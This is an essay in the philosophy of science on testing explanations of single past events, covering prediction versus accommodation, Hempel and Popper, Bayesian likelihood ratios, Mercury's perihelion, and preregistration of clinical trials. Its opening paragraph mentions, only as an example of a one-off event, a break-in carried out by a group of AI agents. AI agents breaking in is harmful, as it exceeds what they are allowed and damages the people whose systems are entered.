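# Can a single past event test an explanation of it, or only predictions?

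## What it means to test an explanation of one event

Testing a hypothesis means looking for evidence that could count against it. Philosophers of science have mostly discussed tests of general hypotheses, such as a law of motion or the claim that a drug lowers blood pressure, where a scientist can set up a new case and watch what happens. But many events people want to explain happened only once, such as the extinction of the dinosaurs, the crash of a particular aircraft, or a break-in by one group of AI agents. Anyone explaining such an event already knows the outcome, which raises doubt about whether the event can test the explanation.

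Suppose a car overturns on a bend. An investigator finds a burst tyre and concludes that the tyre burst at speed and overturned the car. Her explanation fits the accident because she built it to fit. If the car had ended up in the ditch on its wheels, she would have explained that instead. What, then, could count against her explanation?

She used the facts to construct a hypothesis that fits them, which philosophers call accommodation. A prediction is a consequence of a hypothesis that nobody used in constructing it, and it may concern the past or the future. The philosopher Ronald Giere argued in 1984 that accommodated facts give a hypothesis no support, since "these facts had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". Colin Howson replied in 1990 that Giere had confused a source of data, which might have produced various outcomes, with the one outcome it did produce. The content of a hypothesis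 is the same no matter who thought of it or when, so "The tyre burst and overturned the car" is false if the car stayed upright. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) covers the exchange in detail.

Howson also gave a counterexample. An urn holds black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a large number of tickets, putting each one back, and then proposes that the proportion of black tickets in the urn is close to the proportion in the sample. This hypothesis comes directly from the data, and yet the data support it very well.

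Howson seems right about the urn, but the urn is an easy case because everyone accepts the background theory (each draw has the same chance of coming up black) and only one number is left to find. The investigator at the roadside has no such theory. Perhaps the driver swerved to avoid a deer, the car tipped, and the tyre burst when the wheel rim dug into the road. That story fits the overturned car too. So although the accident could have refuted the investigator's explanation, in Howson's sense, it gives her no reason to prefer that explanation to the story about the deer.

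### The accident, the rubber on the road, and other cars

When people say that an explanation "fits the facts", they may mean the event itself, traces the event left behind, or later events of the same kind. These facts bear differently on whether the explanation is correct.

Suppose a car overturned at a bend, and an investigator proposes that a tyre burst first. The accident's traces, meaning the present effects of a past event, might include strips of rubber on the road or a recording from the car's electronics. If the tyre burst first, there should be rubber on the approach to the bend, before the point where the car tipped. When the investigator walks back up the road to look, she is checking a prediction, even though any rubber there has been lying on the road since the accident. Even a fact she already knew may be use-novel, meaning that she did not use it to build the hypothesis it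 supports. Later events of the same kind would be further accidents to cars with the same make of tyre.

Those further accidents are mainly evidence about a different claim. A singular causal claim is that one particular event caused another, such as that this burst tyre overturned this car. A general causal claim is that events of one kind tend to cause events of another kind, such as that burst tyres tend to overturn cars. Either can be true without the other. Smoking causes lung cancer, but a particular smoker's tumour may have come from asbestos. A dropped spanner may start a fire in a workshop even though dropped spanners hardly ever start fires. If ten more tyres of the same make burst next month, the investigator has reason to take a burst more seriously as a possible cause in her own case, but she still doesn't know whether this tyre burst before or after the car tipped.

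Karl Popper, who made refutability the mark of a scientific theory, called a conjecture ad hoc if it was introduced to explain a particular difficulty and could not be tested independently of that difficulty. He also thought it somewhat circular to offer a hypothesis to explain a fact and then cite that fact as the only reason to believe the hypothesis. The circularity objection is weak because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, following Greg Bamford, the fact is evidence for the hypothesis while the hypothesis explains the fact, and these are different relations. The objection about independent testing is much stronger. The burst-tyre explanation escapes it only because someone can go and look at the road.

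### Hempel: an explanation is a prediction that came late

Carl Hempel's account of explanation, the most influential of the twentieth century, holds that to say some events caused another is to say that general laws regularly connect events of those kinds. He set it out for history in a 1942 article, *The Function of General Laws in History*, which, according to *Hempel after 70 years* (2012), started several fruitless decades of debate. His example was a car radiator that cracks on a cold night. The cold alone does not explain the crack, because one also needs laws, for instance that water freezes at a certain temperature and changes its volume when it does.

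Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, made this exact. An explanation is an argument. Its premises state antecedent conditions, C1 to Ck, and general laws, L1 to Lr, and its conclusion, E, describes what happened. They set four requirements:

- E must follow logically from the premises.
- The premises must include general laws, and the derivation must need them.
- The premises must have empirical content, so that experiment or observation could test them at least in principle.
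- The premises must be true.

They required an explanation to be true, not just well confirmed, because new findings can overturn an explanation that once had good evidence behind it. If good evidence were enough, we would have to say that the explanation used to be correct and then stopped being correct. It is more sensible to say that it was never correct and only looked probable.

If someone had written down the same argument before the event, it would have been a prediction. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is fully adequate only if its premises "could have served as a basis for predicting the phenomenon under consideration". Their example was a mercury thermometer put into hot water. The mercury first drops and then rises, because the glass warms and expands before the mercury does. Anyone who knew the laws of expansion and the poor conductivity of glass could have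 predicted this.

Hempel and Oppenheim give the example of a car that turned over "because" a tyre blew out at high speed. They consider this explanation incomplete, since nobody could have predicted the accident from that information alone. They think some incomplete explanations are harmless. If someone says a lump of sugar disappeared because it was put in hot tea, everyone can fill in the missing laws. But if a critic traces the peculiarities of an artist's work to a neurosis, nobody knows how to fill in the rest, and Hempel and Oppenheim accept such an account only as a pointer for further research.

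On this view, testing an explanation of a single event poses no special problem. One tests the laws on other cases and checks whether the antecedent conditions held in this one, so the event itself provides little of the evidence.

### What Popper thought historians take for granted

Popper had given much the same account of causal explanation in 1934. *Karl Popper and the Method of Causal Explanation in Historical Sciences* (Stránský, 2020) reconstructs how he built on it in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). A physicist mainly wants to discover universal laws, while a historian usually has the laws already and wants to explain a singular event. If we explain Giordano Bruno's death by his burning at the stake, we rely on the law that living things die in extreme heat, but we don't bother to state it, and nobody would think that his death tested it.

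Part of the explanation can still be tested. In the same passage, Popper says that historians test singular statements by combining a singular hypothesis with laws that nobody disputes, deducing another past event, and comparing the result with documents or inscriptions. As with the rubber on the road, the investigator uses the laws to infer what trace the supposed cause would have left. If that trace is missing, she will doubt the supposed cause before she doubts the laws.

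Stránský objects that Bruno is an odd example of a historical explanation, since a historian who asks why Bruno died wants to know more than that fire kills. Popper's example of the first partition of Poland in 1772 is closer to a historian's question. The "law" he supplied for it was that if two armies are about equally well armed and led, and one has a tremendous superiority in men, the larger army never loses. Stránský notes that it might lose if disease struck it. A generalisation that allows exceptions cannot guarantee the outcome, and a single contrary outcome cannot refute it.

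William Dray raised a related difficulty. In *The Doctrine of Implicit Law*, he challenged the view that a historical explanation is untenable until someone has verified its law. His best-known example was the claim that Louis XIV died unpopular because his policies harmed French interests. A historian asked for the law behind this claim might offer "rulers whose policies harm their country become unpopular". If she is shown a popular ruler who did harm, she will add a qualification, then another, until the law covers only rulers exactly like Louis in circumstances exactly like his. The only known instance of that law is the case it was supposed to explain, so Hempel's method of testing the law on other cases is no longer possible.

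### Knowing the cause without the law

In a 1959 article on evolutionary theory, Michael Scriven argued that we can explain an event even when we could not have predicted it. His example was paresis, a brain disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in a minority of them. A doctor who knows that a patient has untreated syphilis should predict that he will not get paresis, but if he does get it, the syphilis explains why.

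Hempel did not accept this. By 1962, in *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (Hempel, 1962), he had distinguished deductive explanation from inductive explanation, which used statistical laws. But inductive explanation did not help with paresis, because it required the premises to make the event probable. He later compared the patient to the winner of a sweepstake, since buying a ticket is necessary for winning but does not explain it.

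I doubt that the comparison settles much, because the two sides are answering different questions. Hempel is right that syphilis doesn't explain why this patient got paresis when most people with syphilis don't, but it does explain what gave him paresis. That singular causal claim is true, and the doctor knows it from a general claim that lets her infer the cause from the effect, namely that only syphilis produces paresis. Although the explanation could never have served as a prediction, she can still test it by checking his blood, because finding no sign of past syphilis would be strong evidence against it.

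Elizabeth Anscombe went further in *Causality and Determination* (1971). Suppose I have had contact with only one person who has a certain contagious disease, and I come down with it. I caught it from him, even though if I had asked a doctor beforehand whether I would catch it, she could only have said "maybe". Anscombe held that causation is a matter of one thing coming from another, and that it need not involve any law under which the effect was bound to follow.

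Donald Davidson held that causation requires a law, but that we can know one event caused another without knowing the law. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) he remarked that he could be certain a window broke because a rock struck it, having seen it happen, without being able to say which blows break which windows. He thought that a law covers the two events under some description, though perhaps not the one we use. For example, a hurricane reported on one page of a newspaper may have caused a catastrophe reported on another, but the law covering them would not refer to newspapers. Davidson and Anscombe disagree about what causation is, but on either view an investigator can know that the tyre overturned the car before anyone has a law about overturning cars.

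Davidson saw his window break, however, and most people who explain a past event did not see it happen. In *Single Case Causes*, Cartwright (2015) asks what evidence they can have for their explanations. She argues against people in medicine and public policy who think nobody can tell whether a treatment worked for a particular individual, because that would require knowing what would have happened without it. (The probability of causation, a quantity used in medicine and law, is an attempt to estimate how likely it is that one thing caused another in an individual case.) Cartwright lists things to check that don't require knowing what would have happened otherwise. She imagines swallowing a deadly poison, then an emetic, and surviving, and asks whether the emetic saved her.

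- Few people survive this poison, she took no antidote, and she had not built up a tolerance, so the other explanations of her survival look poor.
- She took the emetic before her body had absorbed too much poison.
- She vomited, which is the step through which an emetic has to work.
- There was a lot of poison in the vomit.
- The effects she did suffer matched the amount of poison that remained.

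Any of these checks could have had the opposite result. Finding no poison in the vomit would have been evidence against the emetic explanation, however well that explanation fitted her survival.

Cartwright still relies on some generality. She holds that "c caused e" is true of an individual only if, under causal principles that hold for that individual, c and other factors actually present were together enough to produce e. These principles need not hold for everyone. Anscombe described causation as one thing coming out of another. Cartwright admits that if causation is sometimes no more than that, she is not sure her kinds of evidence are evidence of it.

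### How much a trace counts

The checks on Cartwright's list are not equally strong, and there is a standard way to say how strong each one is. The likelihood ratio is how probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis divided by how probable it is under a rival. By Bayes' theorem,

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The investigator at the bend might start with even odds between "the tyre burst first" and "the driver swerved first". Once she has filled in the speed and the camber of the road, each explanation entails that the car overturns. The accident therefore has probability 1 under both, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the odds stay even. This is the part of Giere's complaint that is true. The accident does not favour the burst tyre because the rival explanation accounts for it equally well, and this would still be so if she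 had thought of both explanations before the accident.

Now she walks back up the road and finds strips of the tyre well before the bend. Suppose she would find them with probability 0.8 if the tyre burst first, and with probability 0.1 if it burst only as the car went over (wind or passing traffic might have moved them). The ratio is 0.8/0.1, or 8, so even odds become 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%. If she had found no strips there, the ratio would have been 0.2/0.9, and the probability that the tyre burst first would have fallen from 50% to about 18%, so her search could have counted against that explanation.

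The accident does count against some rival explanations, though. Suppose the tyres were sound until the car tipped, the driver merely took the bend a little fast, and only one car in a thousand overturns in those conditions. Then the accident favours the burst tyre over mild speeding by 1,000 to 1. An event counts against any hypothesis that made it improbable, relative to one that made it likely, even if everyone already knew about the event. But if mild speeding on that bend is a thousand times as common as a burst tyre, the two explanations are equally probable after the accident, and we again need the traces to distinguish them.

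The same arithmetic resolves most of the puzzle about paresis. Paresis is unlikely with syphilis but impossible without it, so the ratio is infinite. Hempel asked whether the cause made the event probable, but to find the cause, it matters more whether the rival explanations made the event even less probable.

The 0.8 and the 0.1 are the weak point, because they rest on general knowledge of how tyres break up and how debris moves, which engineers have to get from other tyres on other roads. Testing a claim about one event therefore still depends on general claims, though these are rough tendencies rather than Hempel's exceptionless laws. Cartwright warns that we may be wrong about how strong the link is between evidence and conclusion, and wrong about the evidence itself. In this case, the rubber may have come from a different car. If the investigator settles on 0.8 only after seeing the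 rubber, she may also be unintentionally fitting the number to the find, just as she fitted the burst tyre to the accident.

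## Mercury's orbit: when a known fact can test a theory

The investigator at the bend could walk back up the road and look for rubber she had not yet seen. But often all the facts are already known when someone proposes an explanation. Philosophers who ask whether those facts can still test it usually argue about the orbit of Mercury. In November 1915, Albert Einstein showed that general relativity, his new theory of gravity, accounted for an irregularity in that orbit that astronomers had known about for 56 years.

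Mercury's orbit is an ellipse, and its perihelion is the point closest to the Sun. In Newton's theory, the perihelion would stay where it is if only the Sun pulled on Mercury, but the other planets' pull makes it creep forward. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated that this pull should move it by 526.7 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Laskar (2017), in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*, describes how Le Verrier checked his theory of Mercury against 21 observed passages of the planet across the face of the Sun, the earliest from 1697. Errors of several minutes remained. In 1859 he found that if he added 38 arcseconds a century to the perihelion's motion, every passage fitted to within a second. By 1882 Simon Newcomb, with better data, had raised this extra motion to 42.95 arcseconds a century, according to *Empirical Foundations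 of Relativistic Gravity*.

### A planet and an exponent that fitted

Le Verrier considered whether Venus might be a tenth heavier than astronomers thought. That would have accounted for the missing motion, but it would also have changed the tilt of the Earth's axis too much. He then suggested that an undiscovered planet, which he called Vulcan, or a swarm of smaller bodies lay inside Mercury's orbit. He had good reason to suspect an unseen planet, because in 1846 he had used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to work out where one must be, and Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of that position.

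The Vulcan hypothesis was a singular causal claim that one particular planet was pulling Mercury's perihelion forward. It was also an accommodation, since Le Verrier proposed it to explain motion he could not otherwise account for. People could still test it, because a planet so close to the Sun should sometimes cross the Sun's face, and Le Verrier wondered why nobody had seen it do so. In December 1859 a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote to him that he had watched something cross the Sun that March. Le Verrier visited him unannounced on New Year's Eve, examined his instruments, and reported the sighting to the Academy of Sciences two days later. He kept looking for Vulcan for years, but there is no such planet.

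Neptune and Vulcan began as the same kind of hypothesis, and each fitted the irregularity that had prompted it. When astronomers looked for the two planets, they found only Neptune.

Other astronomers tried changing the law of gravity. Newton's force weakens with the square of the distance. *History of science and the material theory of induction* (Norton, 2010) explains that if the exponent were 2 + λ instead of 2, a planet in a nearly circular orbit would return to its perihelion after 360/√(1 − λ) degrees. In 1894 Asaph Hall proposed a λ of roughly 0.00000016, which he chose because it adds about a tenth of an arcsecond to each orbit, or about 42 arcseconds over the 415 orbits Mercury completes in a century.

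But his law also had to hold for the other planets, and it moves the perihelion of each by the same angle per orbit. The Earth's would move about 10 arcseconds a century. Norton notes that the law moves the perihelia of the Earth and Venus too far. Astronomers could therefore test Hall's exponent against the orbits of these two planets, which they had already observed for centuries, but not against Mercury's.

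### Einstein's two attempts

General relativity gives the extra advance in each orbit, in radians, as

24π³a² / (c²T²(1 − e²)),

where a is half the length of the ellipse, T is the time the planet takes to go round, e measures how far the ellipse departs from a circle, and c is the speed of light. Astronomers and physicists had measured all four already, so the formula contains nothing to adjust. For Mercury it gives 43 arcseconds a century. The observed excess, as Einstein quoted it, was 45, give or take 5. With modern data the agreement is much closer: *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (2024) lists 43.03 ± 0.03 observed against 42.98 calculated. Einstein wrote that he had explained the motion "without having to posit any special hypotheses at all".

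Einstein had done the calculation before. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) describes about 50 pages of notes that he and his friend Michele Besso wrote, mostly in June 1913, while working on an earlier version of the theory. That version leads to the same formula with 10 in place of 24, which gives about 18 arcseconds. At first they got 1,821, because they had made the Sun ten times too heavy and its mass is squared in the result. They also looked for other effects that might supply the missing 25 arcseconds or so, such as the Sun's rotation, but the effect of the rotation was far too small and in the wrong direction. Einstein published none of this, and he kept the earlier theory for two more years.

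Janssen and Renn think Einstein was right to keep the 1913 theory. It would have been hopeless if it had actually predicted 1,800 arcseconds, but explaining less than half of the missing motion was only disappointing. Still, the episode makes it harder to say that Mercury played no part in the development of general relativity. *The Einstein-Besso Manuscript on the Motion of the Perihelion of Mercury*, by the editors of the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein, cites a 1907 letter in which Einstein hoped that a new theory of gravity would explain the anomaly. After he succeeded, he told two colleagues that he had abandoned the 1913 theory partly because it failed to explain the anomaly.

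A theorist can fit a known fact without adjusting any number, by trying many theories and keeping one that matches. Suppose someone tries a hundred theories whose results for Mercury are scattered at random between 0 and 100 arcseconds, and keeps the one closest to 43. One of them will probably come close, so the match is very weak evidence for that theory. Einstein instead looked for equations that keep the same form in any system of coordinates, and he had learned in September 1915 that his old theory failed for rotating ones. According to Norton, requirements like these, which have nothing to do with planets, determined the new theory almost uniquely. Mercury's orbit helped persuade Einstein to abandon the old theory, but it seems to have had little influence on his choice of the new one.

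### Whether the date matters

Popper held that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, one we would have expected to fail if we did not have the theory. He and his successor Imre Lakatos took this to mean that the fact must be unknown, or expected to turn out otherwise, when someone constructs the theory. Philosophers call this temporal novelty. On this view, Mercury's orbit gives general relativity no support, but the bending of starlight by the Sun does support it, because Einstein derived the right amount of bending in the same November 1915 paper and astronomers did not measure it until the eclipse of 1919.

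There seems to be little reason for the date of discovery to matter so much. If Le Verrier had never looked at Mercury and someone had first noticed the excess in 1916, the planet would have moved in the same way, and general relativity would have entailed the same 43 arcseconds. The historian Stephen Brush, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, has also argued that physicists did not give the bending of starlight extra weight for being new. A late date is still useful because it guarantees that nobody built the theory around the fact.

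Elie Zahar proposed in 1973 that a fact is novel if it was not part of the problem that governed the theory's construction, and he gave Mercury's orbit as his example. Michael Gardner later pointed out that Zahar had conflated setting out to explain a fact with using it to build the theory. A theorist can do the first without the second. Einstein had hoped to explain Mercury's orbit since 1907, so it was part of his problem. It was still use-novel, at least in the sense that he did not set anything in the theory to produce the 43 arcseconds per century.

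Most philosophers in the debate have since adopted use-novelty. One drawback, which Douglas and Magnus (2013) note in *State of the field*, is that finding out what a scientist had in mind is much harder than looking up when a measurement took place. Jarrett Leplin objected to the whole idea, arguing that a theorist's hopes and intentions have nothing to do with whether the theory is true.

In later work, John Worrall answers this objection by asking whether a theorist needed the fact to construct the theory, regardless of how she actually thought of it. A theory usually has a core and some quantities that the core does not fix. The core of the wave theory of light is that light is a wave, which leaves open the wavelength of sodium light. If a physicist works out that wavelength from the bright and dark bands that sodium light makes behind two slits, the bands support the wave theory with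 that wavelength filled in only if she already has other reasons to believe that light is a wave. They do not give her a reason to believe that it is. In the same way, Le Verrier could use the excess in Mercury's motion to work out how heavy Vulcan had to be at a given distance from the Sun, provided that Vulcan existed. General relativity had no quantity that needed to be worked out from Mercury's motion, so the excess supports the theory's core.

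### Why a fitted theory is worse off

Worrall's view explains what accommodated evidence fails to support, and a simple calculation shows how much support is lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation* describes another of Howson's examples, besides the urn of tickets. A bulge at the Sun's equator would also make Mercury's orbit rotate, so a defender of Newton could assume a bulge just large enough to produce the observed advance. Newton's theory with that bulge then entails 43 arcseconds, just as general relativity does.

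Suppose Newton's theory with a bulge of unknown size and general relativity start out equally probable, and the bulge was equally likely to add any whole number of arcseconds from 1 to 100. The probability of 43 is then 1/100 under Newton's theory and about 1 under general relativity, so the likelihood ratio is 100 to 1 in favor of general relativity. If a defender of Newton's theory now picks the bulge that yields 43, she raises the 1/100 to 1. But Newton's theory with exactly that bulge was beforehand only a hundredth as probable as Newton's theory with a bulge of unknown size, so the odds are still 100 to 1.

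This calculation doesn't depend on who thought of what first. The fitted theory is penalized for the choices that were open to its defender, and the penalty would be the same if she had simply guessed the right bulge. She could avoid it by measuring the Sun's shape and finding that it bulges by that amount. Howson concludes that prediction has no special value of its own, and he seems to be right wherever we can list the choices and say how probable each one was.

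Often we cannot, and Peter Lipton's argument applies to those cases. A scientist who has to make a theory fit a known fact is under pressure to fudge, that is, to add something that does not belong. When chemists found that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of phlogiston, the stuff that burning things supposedly release, suggested that it had negative weight. That fudge is obvious, but Lipton's point is that fudges are often harder to see, particularly for the theorist, who may honestly think the addition is natural. Someone who predicts a fact without using it to build the theory has had no chance to fudge the theory to fit it. So an outsider who learns that a theorist accommodated a fact has some reason to suspect the theory, even if she cannot find a fudge in it.

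The 1913 notes show how this pressure can work on careful people. Einstein and Besso looked for additional effects because they knew what total they needed. If the Sun's rotation had supplied 25 arcseconds, they would have had little reason to check for a further effect that took the total past 43.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober make a similar argument about curves. Measurements contain errors, so a curve that passes through every point on a graph fits the errors along with the pattern, and it will do badly on new points. They use Hirotugu Akaike's formula, which estimates how well a model will predict by taking the logarithm of the probability it gives the data and subtracting the number of its adjustable parameters. Hitchcock and Sober say that once we have computed this score for two theories, it makes no difference which theorist predicted the data and which accommodated them.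 Lipton's suspicion is likewise reasonable only until we can examine the theory ourselves, and we can see that Einstein's formula has nothing to adjust.

### Ninety-nine tosses of a coin

Patrick Maher gave a well-known argument that prediction matters. One person watches 99 coin tosses, which come out in no apparent order, then writes down the results and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another person writes down all 100 results before the first toss, also with heads in the hundredth place, and the first 99 turn out as he said. Both people have the same hypothesis, and the same 99 tosses agree with it, but nearly everyone would trust the second person more about the last toss.

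Maher argues that the second person probably has a reliable method. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is (1/2)⁹⁹, or about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹. Even if we had thought there was only one chance in a billion that he could foresee coin tosses, it is now far more likely that he can than that he was lucky. The first person would have got her 99 right with or without a method, so her success is no evidence that she has one.

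Marc Lange replied by changing the sequence. If the 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails, and both people expect the alternation to continue, we trust them about equally. Lange argues that the difference in trust in Maher's version comes from the hypothesis. A disorderly list looks like 100 separate claims joined by "and", with the truth of the first 99 giving no evidence about the last. When someone predicts such a list, we suspect that something we have not noticed ties the tosses together. With the alternating list, we can already see what ties them together, so the prediction adds little.

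Lange's variation shows that prediction is not better in itself, but it does not refute Maher's explanation of the original case. The second person's success is evidence about something hidden from us, and it is useful as long as that stays hidden. General relativity is closer to the alternating list, because anyone who can follow the mathematics can see why the 43 arcseconds belong with the rest of the theory.

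Eric Barnes, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, distinguishes strong predictivism, the view that prediction is better in itself, from weak predictivism, the view that it is a sign of some other merit. His own version focuses on a scientist's reasons for endorsing a theory. If she endorses it without relying on a certain fact, she must have other reasons for believing it, and if the fact then agrees with the theory, it supports those reasons too. Einstein fits this description well. In 1952 he told Max Born that his equations would still be convincing without the evidence from Mercury, the bending of light or the third classic test. Barnes's argument works best for people who must rely on an expert's judgement, since a physicist who already knows Einstein's reasons can weigh them directly.

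Roger White has defended a stronger view. He argues that even scientists who know all the evidence cannot be sure how reliably they weigh it, and that a successful prediction gives them some evidence about their reliability. This seems correct, but it shows only that prediction is a useful check on people's judgement, not that a predicted fact is better evidence in itself.

### If the fact is certain, how can it support anything?

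Clark Glymour raised a different problem in 1980. Applied to one theory T instead of the odds between two, Bayes' theorem gives its probability after evidence E as

P(T | E) = P(T) × P(E | T) / P(E).

By 1915 astronomers were certain of Mercury's excess motion, so for them P(E) was 1. If E is certain, it is also certain given T, so P(E | T) is 1 as well. The formula then reduces to P(T | E) = P(T), and Mercury's motion gives general relativity no support. The same would be true of every fact already known, including the overturned car.

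Howson answered that we should use the probabilities we would have if we did not know E. The calculation about the Sun's bulge did this implicitly when it gave 43 arcseconds a probability of 1/100. Those probabilities are sometimes unclear. If nobody had known about Mercury's excess, Einstein would have had one less reason to give up his 1913 theory, and we don't know what he would have believed by 1915. But as with the overturned car, we only need to know how probable each theory makes the excess.

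Daniel Garber suggested another answer in 1983. Einstein had known about the excess for years, but in November 1915 he learned that his new theory entails it, and learning this can raise the theory's probability. Garber's answer fits what happened, since Einstein later said that the result gave him heart palpitations. It works less well for a student who hears the theory and the derivation in the same lecture. She never believes the theory to some degree before learning that it entails the excess, yet Mercury supports the theory for her as much as it did for Einstein. Garber's answer explains why Einstein's confidence rose that month, but we still need probabilities of Howson's kind to say how strongly the excess supports the theory.

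### Which facts shaped the explanation

The investigator at the bend can also test her explanation against a fact she already knew. Suppose she had a photograph of the skid marks for a week before she thought of the burst tyre. If she then realises that a burst tyre would have left marks curving to the left, and the marks in the photograph do, she has tested her explanation, much as Einstein tested his against the known anomaly in Mercury's orbit.

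Her explanation of the accident leaves far more open than general relativity does. She will use many of her facts to settle how fast the car was going, when the tyre burst and what the driver did next. If she works out the speed from the length of the skid marks, their length can no longer support her account. The depth of the dent in the barrier still can, because it also depends on the speed and she has not used it. She should also remember how many other explanations she tried and dropped because they did not fit the marks.

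Later readers of her report will find this hard to check, and she may not be sure herself which facts gave her the idea. Medical researchers deal with the same difficulty by preregistration, recording the hypothesis and the planned analysis before they see the data.

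## Heart-disease trials: why hypotheses are fixed before the data

Researchers running a large clinical trial give some patients a drug and others a placebo, wait several years, and then compare the two groups' deaths, heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and other measures. They judge the drug by one of these measures, called the primary outcome. If they choose it after seeing the results, they can choose one that came out well. Preregistration, which means naming the primary outcome in a public registry beforehand, prevents this if the researchers then keep to it.

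Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared heart-disease trials from before and after researchers had to register them. They collected the 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, meaning a difference that would rarely arise by chance if the treatment did nothing. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, only 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all 25 later trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, before publishing them, but had registered none of the earlier 30.

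Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the data, nearly half of these trials might have reported success, close to the rate before 2000.

### What else changed around 2000

Kaplan and Irvin suggest that registration may have contributed to this fall. Anyone who goes further and says it caused the fall is making a causal claim about a single past event whose outcome they already know. Nobody assigned trials at random to be registered. Since every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the fall.

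Kaplan and Irvin checked some alternative explanations. A new drug is less likely to outperform an effective old drug than a placebo, but the share of trials that used a placebo was similar in the earlier group (60%) and the later one (64%). They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved so much that a new drug could add little benefit. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin say their design does not allow them to conclude that registration was the cause.

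The later trials on their list also used different outcomes to judge the drug, but this doesn't seem to explain the fall in the share showing a benefit. About half of the earlier trials used a measure short of illness or death, such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, and only four of the later ones did. Among the trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, the share showing a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

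A bigger problem is that 18 of the 25 registered trials began before 2000, the year the registry opened, so their researchers cannot have registered them before they started. Kaplan and Irvin write that the registry required researchers to declare their outcomes in advance, but Maziarz writes in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* that researchers were not at first asked for the primary outcome at all. Researchers may have fixed their outcomes in internal protocols, but in that case the protocols, not the registry, kept them from choosing outcomes later.

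Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in the preprint *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, have stronger evidence. They studied 4,810 drug trials and counted a trial as preregistered only if researchers had registered it by the day it started. If researchers report whatever they find, results that just reach significance should be about as common as results that just miss it. For primary outcomes, the frequency of results jumped at the significance threshold in the trials that were not preregistered, but not in the preregistered ones. Secondary outcomes showed no jump in either group, as one would expect if researchers are tempted to adjust only the result that decides whether the trial succeeded. The difference persisted when Decker and Ottaviani compared trials with the same sponsor, although more careful researchers may still be more likely to register early.

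### How searching produces a match

In *HARKing* (1998), the psychologist Norbert Kerr named the practice of "hypothesizing after the results are known", which he defined as presenting a hypothesis that the results suggested as if one had held it before seeing them. He suspected that the practice did more harm than good, but conceded that the question was open.

A researcher can mislead herself in this way without inventing data. Maziarz describes a simulation by Joseph Simmons and colleagues in which researchers could make five common choices after seeing their data, such as which of two outcomes to report and whether to add more observations. Together, these choices raised the chance of a false positive from 5% to over 60%.

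Someone explaining a single event faces the same problem. Suppose the investigator at the bend lists 20 candidate causes, such as worn brakes, a phone call and a patch of oil, and searches the service history, phone records and road reports for something that matches each one. Suppose also that each candidate unrelated to the accident has a 5% chance of matching some record by coincidence, independently of the others. If the real cause is not on her list, the chance that nothing matches is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false match is about 64%. If she had checked only one candidate, it would have been 5%.

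Now suppose she finds exactly one match, for worn brakes. If the real cause is certain to match, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.05, or 20 to 1 in favour of worn brakes over a cause that is not on her list. This ratio is the same whether she checked one candidate or all 20. But suppose she initially thought there was an even chance that the cause was on her list, and had no reason to prefer one candidate to another. Then worn brakes started with a probability of 1/40, against 1/2 for an unlisted cause, and the match makes the two equally likely. If a mechanic had already given her reason to think worn brakes as likely as an unlisted cause, the same match would make them 20 times as likely.

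A reader told only that the brakes matched can't tell which of these calculations to do. To judge the match, he needs to know how many candidates she checked and what reasons she had for each before she looked.

When we can't examine a theory ourselves, it helps to know how the scientist arrived at it. In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny builds her theory from the first part and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all of it. Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, that is, fit her theory to errors in the first part. We have no such evidence about Annie. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation, or building a theory to fit data already in hand, is a bad method only when the scientist does not guard against overfitting. Readers of a trial report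 often can't tell whether the researchers guarded against it, because the report may leave out the outcomes they dropped.

### Whether the timing matters

Mark Rubin, also a psychologist, argues that forming a hypothesis after seeing the result does not make the hypothesis worse. In *The Costs of HARKing* (2022), he imagines a researcher who has some students eat an apple every day for a week, measures various outcomes, and finds that their mood improves. She then searches the literature and learns that vitamin C improves mood and that apples contain a lot of it. From these earlier findings she deduces that apples improve mood, and presents this as her hypothesis. Readers can ask how plausible the hypothesis was on the earlier findings alone, and then how much support the new result adds. Rubin calls this a post hoc prediction. It is not accommodation, because the deduction does not depend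 on the apple study's result.

Kerr had considered this argument, which requires people to work out how probable they would have thought a result if they didn't already know it. He wrote that this may be "difficult or even impossible". Rubin replies that hindsight may distort researchers' private opinions, but they have to give public reasons for their hypotheses, and other people can check those reasons.

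I think Rubin is right that the researcher's reasons do not get worse because she found them late. But if the apples had improved the students' sleep instead, she could have searched the literature again and might well have found a reason for that too. Readers can check that her two findings imply better mood, but they cannot learn from this how many other results she could have explained just as well.

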